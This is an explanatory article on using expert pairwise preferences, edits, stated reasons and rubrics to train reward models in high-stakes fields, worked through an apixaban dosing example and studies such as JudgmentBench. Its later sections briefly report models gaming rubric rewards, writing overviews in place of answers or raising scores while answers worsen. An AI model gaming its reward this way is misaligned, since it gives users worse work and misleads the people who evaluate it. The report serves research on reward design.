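# Expert edits, stated reasons and pairwise preferences as training signals for reward models in high-stakes domains

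## How an expert's judgement becomes a reward

A reward model scores answers, and developers train it on human judgements. They use the scores to train another model, usually a large language model, or to select the best of several answers. The method is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training data are usually pairwise preferences, which are labels that mark which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In medicine, law and finance, the people judging answers are often professionals, who can also edit an answer and write down their reasons (many papers call a stated reason a rationale). Researchers disagree about which of these records improves a reward model most for the expert time it takes.

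### One correction, three records

A language model drafts the discharge record for a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. It enters apixaban, a blood thinner, at 5 mg twice daily. The physician who checks the draft wants 2.5 mg. The patient is 84 and has a serum creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) of 1.7 mg/dl.

The official US label supports the physician. According to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, revised in April 2025, most patients with the nonvalvular form of the condition should take 5 mg twice daily. The dose falls to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or older, body weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dl or more. This patient meets the age and creatinine criteria, so the lower dose applies at any weight. The label also warns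 of serious, potentially fatal bleeding. Xu (2026), in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on legal liability, describes a hypothetical case involving nearly the same mistake and treats it as a clear medication-safety error, not a difference of clinical opinion.

The physician can leave this judgement behind in any of three forms.

| Format | What the physician does | What the training data then hold |
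|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Picks the better of two whole records, A with 5 mg and B with 2.5 mg | Both records and the label "B is better" |
| Field-level edit | Changes the dose field in the draft from 5 mg to 2.5 mg | The draft, the edited version and the name of the changed field |
| Edit with a stated reason | Makes the same change and writes "age 84 and creatinine 1.7, so two of the three reduction criteria" | All of the above and the sentence |

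A learner can infer from the choice that record B deserves a higher score than record A, but not which difference between them is responsible. If the drafting model wrote the two records separately, they differ in many places, and B may also be shorter or list the follow-up appointments more fully. Such incidental differences tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, unless one of them correlates with the better records and becomes a spurious feature. The chosen answer is also often better than the alternative shown without being correct in any absolute sense, a problem that Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls subtle but important. If both records list a dangerous dose of 5 mg, a physician still has to pick one, and the label then favours a record with that dose.

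Only the dose changed, so the dose must account for the improvement, and the edit also supplies the correct value. How much more a learner can conclude depends on what it assumes about the physician. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick the option they value most. In a comparison, the set contains the two options shown, while in a correction it contains every correction the person could have made. On that reading, 2.5 mg twice daily is better than 5 mg, and also better than 2.5 mg once daily or removing apixaban from the list. Drawing the last two conclusions is risky because nobody saw the physician consider those alternatives. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that assumes the wrong set of options can draw the wrong conclusions about the reward.

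A correction can also be read more modestly, as showing only that the improved version is better than the original. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on six types of simulated feedback in control tasks such as walking robots, and entered each correction as a pair with the corrected behaviour preferred. For text, a designer must first decide what counts as one correction, because a physician may fix a dose and reword a sentence in the same pass. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinicians' changes to AI-drafted notes, split each edited note into "atomic edits", the smallest changes that serve a single intent.

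Neither reading of the edit recovers the rule. A change from 5 mg to 2.5 mg fits the label's criteria, but it also fits "halve the dose for anyone over 80" and "the lower dose is safer". The last of these could kill people, since *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion* (2025) cites earlier research that linked unwarranted low dosing of apixaban to as much as a fivefold increase in stroke risk. Too high a dose is also risky. *Current Real-World Status of Off-Label Under- and Over-Dose of Direct Oral Anticoagulants* (2025) reports about three times the hazard of major bleeding with overdoses of this class of drug among patients who had undergone ablation, a procedure for atrial fibrillation, although the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 8.55).

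A learner also won't necessarily infer the rule from seeing many examples of prescribers' habits, because it may copy their mistakes. *Prevalence of Potentially Inappropriate Apixaban Prescribing Within a Single-Centre Tertiary Hospital* (2026) reports an audit in which 53 (41%) of the 128 patients who started on 2.5 mg of apixaban for atrial fibrillation received a potentially inappropriate dose.

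The stated reason gives the learner the two facts in the chart that decide the dose and refers it to the criteria, so it can work out cases that the physician never saw. For example, a patient of 79 with the same creatinine and a weight of 70 kg meets only one criterion and should stay on 5 mg. In the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, a statement in words stands for all the behaviours that fit it, while an edit stands for one. Using the reason takes an extra step, since something has to connect the sentence to the records it covers, and a vague sentence ("dose too high") covers very little.

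### From choices to scores

In classical reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, as a game supplies points. A hospital has no such score for a discharge record, so developers have to learn the reward from people. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, describes the most common way to build a reward model. Developers add one small output layer to a language model, and this layer turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score.

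To fit the scores to choices they need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a strength $p > 0$ and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. A neural network produces numbers of either sign, so developers write each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ is the score. For a prompt $x$ (here the patient's chart) and two records $y_1$ and $y_2$:

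$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the record with 2.5 mg a score of 2.0 and the record with 5 mg a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $1/(1+e^{-1.5}) = 1/1.223 = 0.82$, so the model predicts that a physician will prefer the lower dose 82% of the time. A physician who knows the drug's label would prefer it almost every time. The difference would have to reach 4.6 for the model to predict 99%.

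Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. This matters more in a hospital than in a chatbot. A score of 2.0 does not mean that a record is fit to sign, and it cannot be compared with another patient's score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt, even a different amount for every patient, leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

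Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred record and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example the loss is 0.20. It would be 0.69 if the two records had equal scores, and 1.70 if the scores were swapped. The pressure to change the scores is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, which is 0.18 in the example and 0.82 after the swap, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly soon have little effect on its training. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once, to keep the model from memorising the pairs.

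An edit can enter this loss unchanged, with the edited version as $y_w$ and the draft as $y_l$. The loss doesn't include the name of the field or the stated reason, and each pair contributes at most one bit, the direction of the preference. Even when raters use a graded scale from "slightly better" to "much better", developers commonly keep only the direction for training.

Once trained, a reward model can score records that no physician has seen, and developers put this to work in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N sampling: the drafting model writes N records and the software shows the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep the best and fine-tune the drafting model on them. Full RLHF uses reinforcement learning to raise the expected score of whatever the drafting model $\pi$ writes:

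$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is a penalty that grows as $\pi$ moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same model before this stage of training. Without it, the drafting model could start producing kinds of text that the reward model no longer scores accurately. All these methods inherit the reward model's errors, so if it scores the two apixaban doses alike, none of them will favour the right one.

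### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. The derivation starts from the objective above, whose best solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with a high reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

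$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

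A record's implicit score $s(y)$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred record and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the rejected record has the higher score.

The older route takes two stages, and during the second the drafting model must keep writing new answers for the reward model to score. DPO needs one stage and a fixed file of pairs, which, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), makes it much simpler to implement and more stable in training. But DPO learns only from the pairs in the file, while a separate reward model can extend the physicians' judgement to new drafts. Both routes rest on the Bradley-Terry model, and when a choice alone doesn't show why a physician preferred one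 draft, neither route supplies the reason.

Edits also allow supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the language model learns to reproduce the edited version. SFT does not use the draft, so it needs no preference model. It treats every word of the edited version as worth copying.

### Rubrics and raters

An expert can also set down a judgement before seeing any answer by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for which an answer earns or loses points. A rubric for the discharge record might award points for a blood-thinner dose that fits the patient's age, weight and kidney function. A grader, often another language model, checks the answer against the criteria, and developers can use the total directly as a reward. Because the criteria are written in advance, they can miss errors that the expert did not foresee. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which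 the same grader, using the same rubric, gave practically the same score to a safe answer and a version with a hundredfold dose error. The researchers found that rubrics work best when they check specific facts. When they removed such criteria from one set of machine-written rubrics, the share of hard cases in which a correct and a false answer tied rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Raters' qualifications also vary considerably. An expert rater has professional qualifications in the subject, and a crowd worker is a paid rater whom a company recruits without such qualifications, but studies draw the line differently. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has two expert labels and two crowd-worker labels for each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref's experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a higher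 standard, using raters such as tenured scholars who work on the exact topic and a senior expert to settle disagreements. Jeong and colleagues used 11 nurse practitioners with experience of hospital care. Farrow and colleagues recruited 12 clinical reviewers, including four medical students. A finding about "experts" in one study may therefore not apply to another.

### Why high-stakes work is harder

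The apixaban correction inserts two characters, a "2" and a decimal point. Errors this small barely change how a text looks, and overall quality scores can miss them. Farrow and colleagues planted single errors in otherwise unchanged medical answers. Clinicians judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment, yet both versions often received the same score under the rubrics of the medical benchmarks. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), a study in a Dutch hospital, found a milder version of the problem. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. Total scores for completeness, correctness and conciseness did not differ between the two groups, but both of a summary's reviewers trusted it for 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the machine's.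 When drafts are this good on average, most of what a reward model still has to learn concerns a small number of details.

Qualified experts are few and busy. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2026) describes expert review of AI-drafted summaries as the gold standard, but "prohibitively slow and expensive" for routine checks. The nurse practitioners in the study by Jeong and colleagues took 22.5 hours to make 75 judgements, or 18 minutes per judgement. Developers in other fields increasingly let strong models write their training data, but Lambert names healthcare and law as areas that still need people.

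In mathematics and programming, software can get round the shortage by checking an answer against a known solution or running the code. A programmer could write such a check for the apixaban rule. There is no answer key for the rest of the record, such as which findings to mention, how firmly to state a diagnosis and what to leave to the family doctor. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer". Experts do not always agree on these matters. When two of Farrow and colleagues' reviewers looked at the same planted error, they agreed on whether it was clinically significant in 69% of cases.

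Advocates of pairwise preferences argue that judging is easier than writing, so an expert can compare answers well even when writing a good one would take far longer. Advocates of edits reply that a physician who has found a wrong dose has already done most of the work of correcting it, and that a choice between two answers does not record where the error is or how to fix it. Advocates of stated reasons think that even an edit does not give the rule behind it. They disagree on five questions. The first is how to train on an edit without penalizing the text that the physician left alone. The second is whether the size of an edit measures the size of the error, since edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the edited version) can be two characters for a dangerous dose and hundreds for a reworded paragraph. The third is whether an expert's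 edit is safe to imitate, since not every edit is grounded, meaning supported by information in the drafting model's input. The last two are whether experts and crowd workers give different labels, and what an hour of expert time yields in each format.

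## The case for pairwise preferences

Supporters of pairwise preferences argue that people compare more reliably than they score, and that comparing takes less time. For example, a lawyer who hesitates between giving a memo six or seven out of ten can often say at once which of two memos is better. Supporters also think a choice can reflect qualities that experts recognise but could not have listed beforehand, such as the persuasiveness of a brief. The argument is much older than language models, and much of the evidence for it comes from psychology and school examinations.

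### From handwriting to exam scripts

The theory dates from 1927, when the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to turn choices into measurements. Thurstone started from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always pick the same one, because the impression that each sample makes varies. Thurstone defined a scale on which these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value, and took the person to prefer whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. How often one sample wins then shows how far apart the typical values lie. In the simplest version of the law, the impressions have the same spread $\sigma$ for every sample and do not influence each other, and the distance is

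$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,x_{12}$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of wins. If physicians prefer one discharge record to another 82% of the time, $x_{12}$ is 0.92 and the records lie $1.3\sigma$ apart. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same idea with a slightly different curve.

*Let's stop marking exams* (Pollitt, 2004), a paper from a Cambridge examination board, proposed grading school exams by pairwise comparison. Under ordinary marking, examiners make many small judgements and add up the points, and Pollitt saw no reason why the total should match the overall quality of the work. When examiners met to set the minimum mark for an A, they regularly found that some scripts above it did not deserve the grade and some below it did. Asking examiners for one overall mark has a different problem. Pollitt quotes the psychologist Donald Laming,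 who wrote that "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". An examiner who gives an essay a B is comparing it with essays they remember, which differ from one examiner to the next.

A direct comparison avoids this. Suppose that examiner $j$ sees a script of quality $q$ as worth $q + b_j$, where $b_j$ is the examiner's personal leniency. Comparing two scripts gives

$$(q_1 + b_j) - (q_2 + b_j) = q_1 - q_2$$

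and the leniency cancels out. A strict examiner and a generous one should therefore pick the same script, even if they would have given it very different marks.

Pairwise comparison has worked well in schools. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays on flood management. Each judge made 150 comparisons, so each essay was compared about 12 times, and software increasingly paired essays of similar quality. The reliability of the resulting order was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The paper also cites an Australian study in which quality estimates from comparisons of 30 children's stories correlated at 0.92 with an experienced examiner's marks. This supports the validity of the comparisons, but it also means careful marking would have produced a similar order.

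Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, argue that the literature treats the psychological basis of comparative judgement superficially, including the idea that humans are better at comparative than at absolute judgement. Whitehouse and Pollitt themselves list the lack of visible criteria as a flaw, because a choice doesn't show what the judge rewarded. Pollitt reports that untrained judges attended to only a few features of a performance, which changed with the level of the work.

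Pollitt's main worry was cost. Placing one script precisely would take nearly 20 well-chosen comparisons, and the board could afford about 10. Developers of reward models have less reason to worry, because they need the model to learn what good answers have in common. It can do so from single comparisons spread over thousands of prompts, without a precise score for each answer in the training data.

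Pollitt also calculated that a comparison shows most about the distance between two items when they are evenly matched, which is less encouraging for high-stakes work. If one item wins with probability $p$, the information relative to an even match is $4p(1-p)$, which is 96% at $p = 0.6$, 64% at 0.8 and 36% at 0.9. A physician who knows the apixaban label would choose the better record with a probability of about 0.99, where the figure is 4%. That choice shows which record is better but almost nothing about how much better. A record with a dangerous dose and one with a clumsy sentence can therefore get the same preference label if each is obviously worse than its alternative.

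### The JudgmentBench experiment

For a long time nobody could compare professionals' pairwise choices with their scores on the same work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected both from practising lawyers for *JUDGMENTBENCH*. The team came from Stanford University, the data company Snorkel AI and Harvey, which makes legal AI software. They took 30 tasks from Harvey's private benchmark, 16 in transactional work and 14 in litigation. One task was to revise an indemnification clause in a client's favour, and another was to draft counter-arguments to a summary judgment brief. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it.

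The researchers needed a correct ranking that did not depend on either method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write every document at three levels of quality. The prompt set analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". A lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed several ways to vary quality and judged this one realistic. The model produced 50 versions of each document at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

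Of the 51 lawyers, 11 worked at two large US firms and took part pro bono, while Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. They had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs, which also takes three judgements. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in 242 hours, excluding a few very long recorded times.

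| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-quality document | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgements on a task and compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended one. A correlation of 1 means the orders match, and −1 means they are reversed. The win rate is based on individual judgements, and guessing would give 0.5. The advantage of comparisons was statistically clear on both measures. Eight language models also did better with comparisons when they repeated the exercise as graders. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had a win rate of 0.890 with comparisons and 0.465 with rubrics.

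Pooling explains most of the gap between the two results for comparisons. Each pair of levels within a task had 17 comparisons on average. If each comparison is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. The lower figure is more worrying for anyone training a reward model. A single lawyer's choice went against the intended order a third of the time, and it matched the majority of the other lawyers only 66% of the time. Training can average out these errors, but only if there are enough choices and the errors are random.

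Pooling could not correct the rubric scores in the same way, because a rubric that misses a difference will miss it every time. The better and worse documents received the same number of points in about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria. When the points differed, the better document scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower. When excellent documents were compared with good ones, the excellent document received more points in 13.3% of cases and fewer in 11.1%.

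A likely reason is that many criteria test whether a document covers a required point, and a competent draft covers it at any of the three levels. The rubrics were still mostly on topic. The researchers examined 84 criteria from five rubrics, and 80% matched one of the six qualities they had varied, usually completeness. They acknowledge that other rubrics might have done better, so the result is evidence against these rubrics on this kind of difference and weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

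### Quality or length

In 99.3% of the comparisons in JudgmentBench, the document intended to be better was also longer, so a program that only counted words would have picked the better document far more often than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. They kept the excellent documents, regenerated the weaker ones to be longer than the excellent ones, and had 12 of the lawyers rejudge 300 of their earlier pairs. The lawyers chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

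To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, they used a simple model in which $L$ is the contribution of length and $Q$ is everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the difference between the two shares gives $L = 13.3$ percentage points, which leaves $Q = 7.0$. About 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance was thus associated with length. Under the model, lawyers would have chosen the excellent document 57% of the time if both had been equally long. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57% for the share of the advantage that remains after removing length.

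Some of the effect of length may be legitimate. Careful legal analysis covers exceptions and competing readings, which takes space. The model may also have improved the weaker documents when it rewrote them at greater length, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them. The researchers found no sign that lawyers favoured the longer document more strongly when the gap in length was larger, although one might expect this if they were simply rewarding length.

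A reward model would have trouble separating these explanations. Yang and colleagues predicted the lawyers' choices from surface features alone, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On tasks left out of training, their predictor reached an AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same choices could predict them about as well without learning any law. A model trained with that reward model would then be rewarded for writing longer memos.

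The results by seniority also cast some doubt on the idea that choices capture what experts know but cannot list. If that were the main reason comparisons do better, their advantage should be largest among the most experienced lawyers. Yet the win rates were 0.743 for comparisons and 0.555 for rubrics among lawyers with 4 to 7 years in practice, and 0.557 and 0.506 among those with 20 years or more. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. Senior lawyers may also have less patience with long documents, or their idea of an excellent memo may differ from the one in the prompt.

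A comparison took about 40% as long as a rubric score, but Yang and colleagues note that some of the speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer text. Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Rating and ranking preparedness characteristics important for veterinary workplace clinical training* cites findings that pairwise comparisons are quicker than rating scales in specific cases, and notes that ratings tend to bunch at the top of the scale. In *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, a randomised trial, panellists who ranked items were no faster than those who rated them and found the task harder. But they had to order whole lists, which is more demanding than choosing between two items.

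### Ratings and comparisons in translation

Translation researchers tested pairwise comparisons years before JudgmentBench, and their results were less favourable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) collected judgements of 800 machine translations of TED talks from German into English for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen people rated the translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared them in 400 pairs. All were university students who were fluent or native speakers of German and English, so none counts as an expert rater.

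This study found no statistically significant difference in reliability between ratings and pairwise preferences, but people often cite it as proof that preferences are less reliable. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) is one example. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.231 for ratings and 0.239 for comparisons. Standardising each person's scores raised agreement on ratings to 0.282, which was not significantly higher than for comparisons. When people judged the same items twice, they were more consistent with themselves in comparisons (0.509, against 0.401 for ratings), but this difference was not significant either.

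Standardising means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the rater's spread, which removes personal leniency. Pollitt argued for comparisons because they cancel leniency, and here standardising did much the same for ratings. But each rater must score enough similar items for the average to reflect their leniency. If one physician at a hospital checks only the hardest cases, a low average may reflect the cases rather than the physician's strictness.

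The training results support ratings more strongly than the labelling results do. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the standardised ratings and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons. They correlated each reward model's scores with a measure of how many edits separate a translation from a human reference. Ignoring the sign, the correlation was 0.22 with ratings and 0.13 with comparisons. When they used each reward model to train a translation system, the system's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons.

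These are small gains from a tiny dataset and an old type of model, and the same 800 translations gave twice as many items to rate as pairs to compare. But one explanation for the gains still applies. Raters found it hard to choose between two similar or similarly bad translations, and they cannot record in a comparison that both are bad, as they can with ratings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objected more broadly that researchers had promoted pairwise preferences for summarisation without evaluating their reliability.

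### Rubrics as rewards

JudgmentBench measures how well people order finished documents, and Yang and colleagues did not train a reward model. A method that judges answers well can still provide a poor training signal. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that two reward models were much better than a checklist method at picking the preferred answer in a standard benchmark, yet were generally less useful for training. Rubrics could therefore do worse in Yang and colleagues' comparison and still provide the better reward.

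The best-known evidence for rubric-based rewards in medicine comes from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, based on a reference answer. Each criterion $c_j$ counts as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and has a weight $w_j$. The basic form of the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

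$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this number can be interpreted on its own and compared across patients. But the penalty for a serious error depends on the other criteria in the rubric. If a rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to the right apixaban dose, 0.7 to follow-up appointments and 0.3 to plain wording, a record that fails only on the dose scores 0.50. Adding ten more criteria with a weight of 0.7 each, all of which the record meets, raises its score to 0.89.

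Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a variant in which a language model, acting as judge, reads the whole rubric and gives one overall mark. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these marks scored 35.9% on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Otherwise similar models scored 23.9% when the judge gave marks from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. Across their main experiments, the relative gain over marks without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

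This shows that a rubric helps a language model give marks, but not that rubrics beat pairwise preferences, because none of the alternatives was a reward model trained on preferences. Pollitt would also have expected a judge to do badly when asked for a mark out of ten. HealthBench grades with rubrics, which may favour models trained on rubrics. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions does not have this problem.

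Gunjal and colleagues also found that machine-written rubrics worked about as well as physicians' rubrics (35.9% against 34.8%), provided the machine had a reference answer. Yang and colleagues call it an open question whether this holds in fields such as law, where experts may dispute the reference answer.

The checklist study compared checklists with two reward models trained on preferences. Each method picked the better of two answers, and the researchers then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs with DPO. On FollowBench, which tests whether answers satisfy every constraint in an instruction, the checklist method raised the score from 71.4% to 75.3%, while the reward models lowered it to 69.5% and 70.4%. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, one of the reward models had a win rate of 44.8%, against 36.2% for the checklists. So checklists helped most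 where the instruction could be broken into requirements. The tasks were everyday requests, and a much larger language model wrote and graded the checklists, so it is hard to say what would happen with physicians or lawyers.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a method in which a language model compares two answers using a rubric that it adapts to them. The method scored higher on average across tests for reward models than a conventional reward model with the same 8-billion-parameter base, trained on 26 million preference pairs. On one test of predicting human preferences, a larger version scored 82.3, against 79.6 for the best conventional reward model with open weights. The result favours rubrics as a way of reaching a judgement, but the method still compares answers in pairs, and the test uses human choices as its standard.

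*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) combines the formats. One model writes a rubric, and another uses it to predict which of two answers people preferred. Training rewards both models when the prediction is right. Experts only have to choose, and the system searches for criteria that explain their choices. This would answer the complaint that a choice doesn't show the criteria behind it, as long as the system finds the experts' own criteria and not merely ones that lead to the same choices. If lawyers tend to pick longer memos, a rubric that rewards exhaustive coverage could predict their choices well even if they had other reasons for choosing them.

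Models can exploit rubrics too. In early experiments for the checklist study, models sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers had to add a general requirement to address the request directly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this problem in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, where a model can raise its rubric score while its answers get worse. However, rubric rewards do not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment with expert-curated criteria in which the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81 answers, while the average length fell by a third. The average score during training peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined.

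### What carries over to edits

The lawyers in JudgmentBench never edited a document, so the experiment cannot show whether a choice is worth more than an edit. Like a choice, an edit is a relative judgement, and Berger and colleagues call pairs of a draft and its edited version reliable preferences "by construction". The oldest argument for comparing over scoring is that an expert's leniency cancels out. It also cancels out in an edit, so this argument gives no reason to prefer choices to edits.

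A reward model could learn to favor longer records from edits as well as from choices. If physicians usually edit by adding warnings and missing details, the edited versions will tend to be longer. But a correction from 5 mg to 2.5 mg barely changes the record's length, so length cannot explain why that edited version is better.

The 1.92 minutes per comparison is the time it took to choose between two finished documents. Yang and colleagues had no reason to measure how long it would have taken to repair one, but we would also need that figure to compare how much an hour of expert time yields in each format.

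Pairwise preferences have the clearest advantage when quality depends on the whole document. A partner at a law firm may find one brief more persuasive than another because of its structure, its emphasis and the arguments it leaves out. Choosing the better brief takes a couple of minutes, while editing the weaker one to the same standard could mean rewriting it. But an expert who judges a long medical record by a quick overall impression can easily miss one wrong dose.

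## The case for edits

Supporters of edits argue that a correction shows where an answer was wrong and what it should have said instead, while a pairwise preference shows only which of two answers is better overall. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that users who edit a draft need the result themselves, so they have a reason to get it right that a paid annotator may lack.

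### How much information an edit can carry

A pairwise preference carries at most one bit, the information in the outcome of a fair coin toss. An edit has many more possible outcomes. Suppose a medication record has 12 fields, at most one of them is wrong, and each could hold seven values other than the one in the draft. The physician either approves the record or changes one of 12 fields to one of seven values:

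$$1 + 12 \times 7 = 85 \text{ outcomes}, \qquad \log_2 85 \approx 6.4 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying the same correction with yes-or-no questions would take at least seven questions, even if each one halved the remaining possibilities. Asking a physician to compare two records that the drafting model happened to write rarely divides the possibilities so evenly. If any number of fields could be wrong, there would be $8^{12}$ outcomes and the limit would rise to 36 bits.

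These figures are upper bounds. An outcome carries more information the more surprising it is, and the average over all outcomes is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$. The entropy reaches 6.4 bits only if all 85 outcomes are equally likely. If half the drafts need no correction and the other half need each of the 84 possible corrections equally often, it falls to 4.2 bits. If the drafting model nearly always errs on the dose, and nearly always doubles it, the edit adds little that a learner could not have guessed. Predictable choices lose information too: one that goes the expected way 82% of the time carries about 0.68 bits. The useful amount shrinks further if the physician makes a slip or relies on something that is not in the chart.

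The reward model must also be able to use the information in an edit. When developers train on edits with the Bradley-Terry loss, the edited version is always labeled as preferred, so the label adds no information. The model can learn only from the difference between the two texts, and some researchers have designed losses for edits to make better use of that difference.

Real corrections can be far more predictable than those in the 12-field example. *SenseAI* (Kabalisa, 2026) describes 1,439 records of financial news about 40 US-listed companies. A language model, GPT-5.2 in most cases, labelled each news item on a five-step scale from bearish to bullish and wrote out its reasoning. A single reviewer, a postgraduate finance student, then accepted or corrected the label. A choice among five labels can carry up to 2.3 bits. But the reviewer left 49.1% of the labels unchanged, made minor corrections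 to 49.7% and moderate ones to 1.3%, and never reversed a label's direction. This distribution contains about 1.1 bits per decision, and knowing whether each correction went up or down could add at most half a bit.

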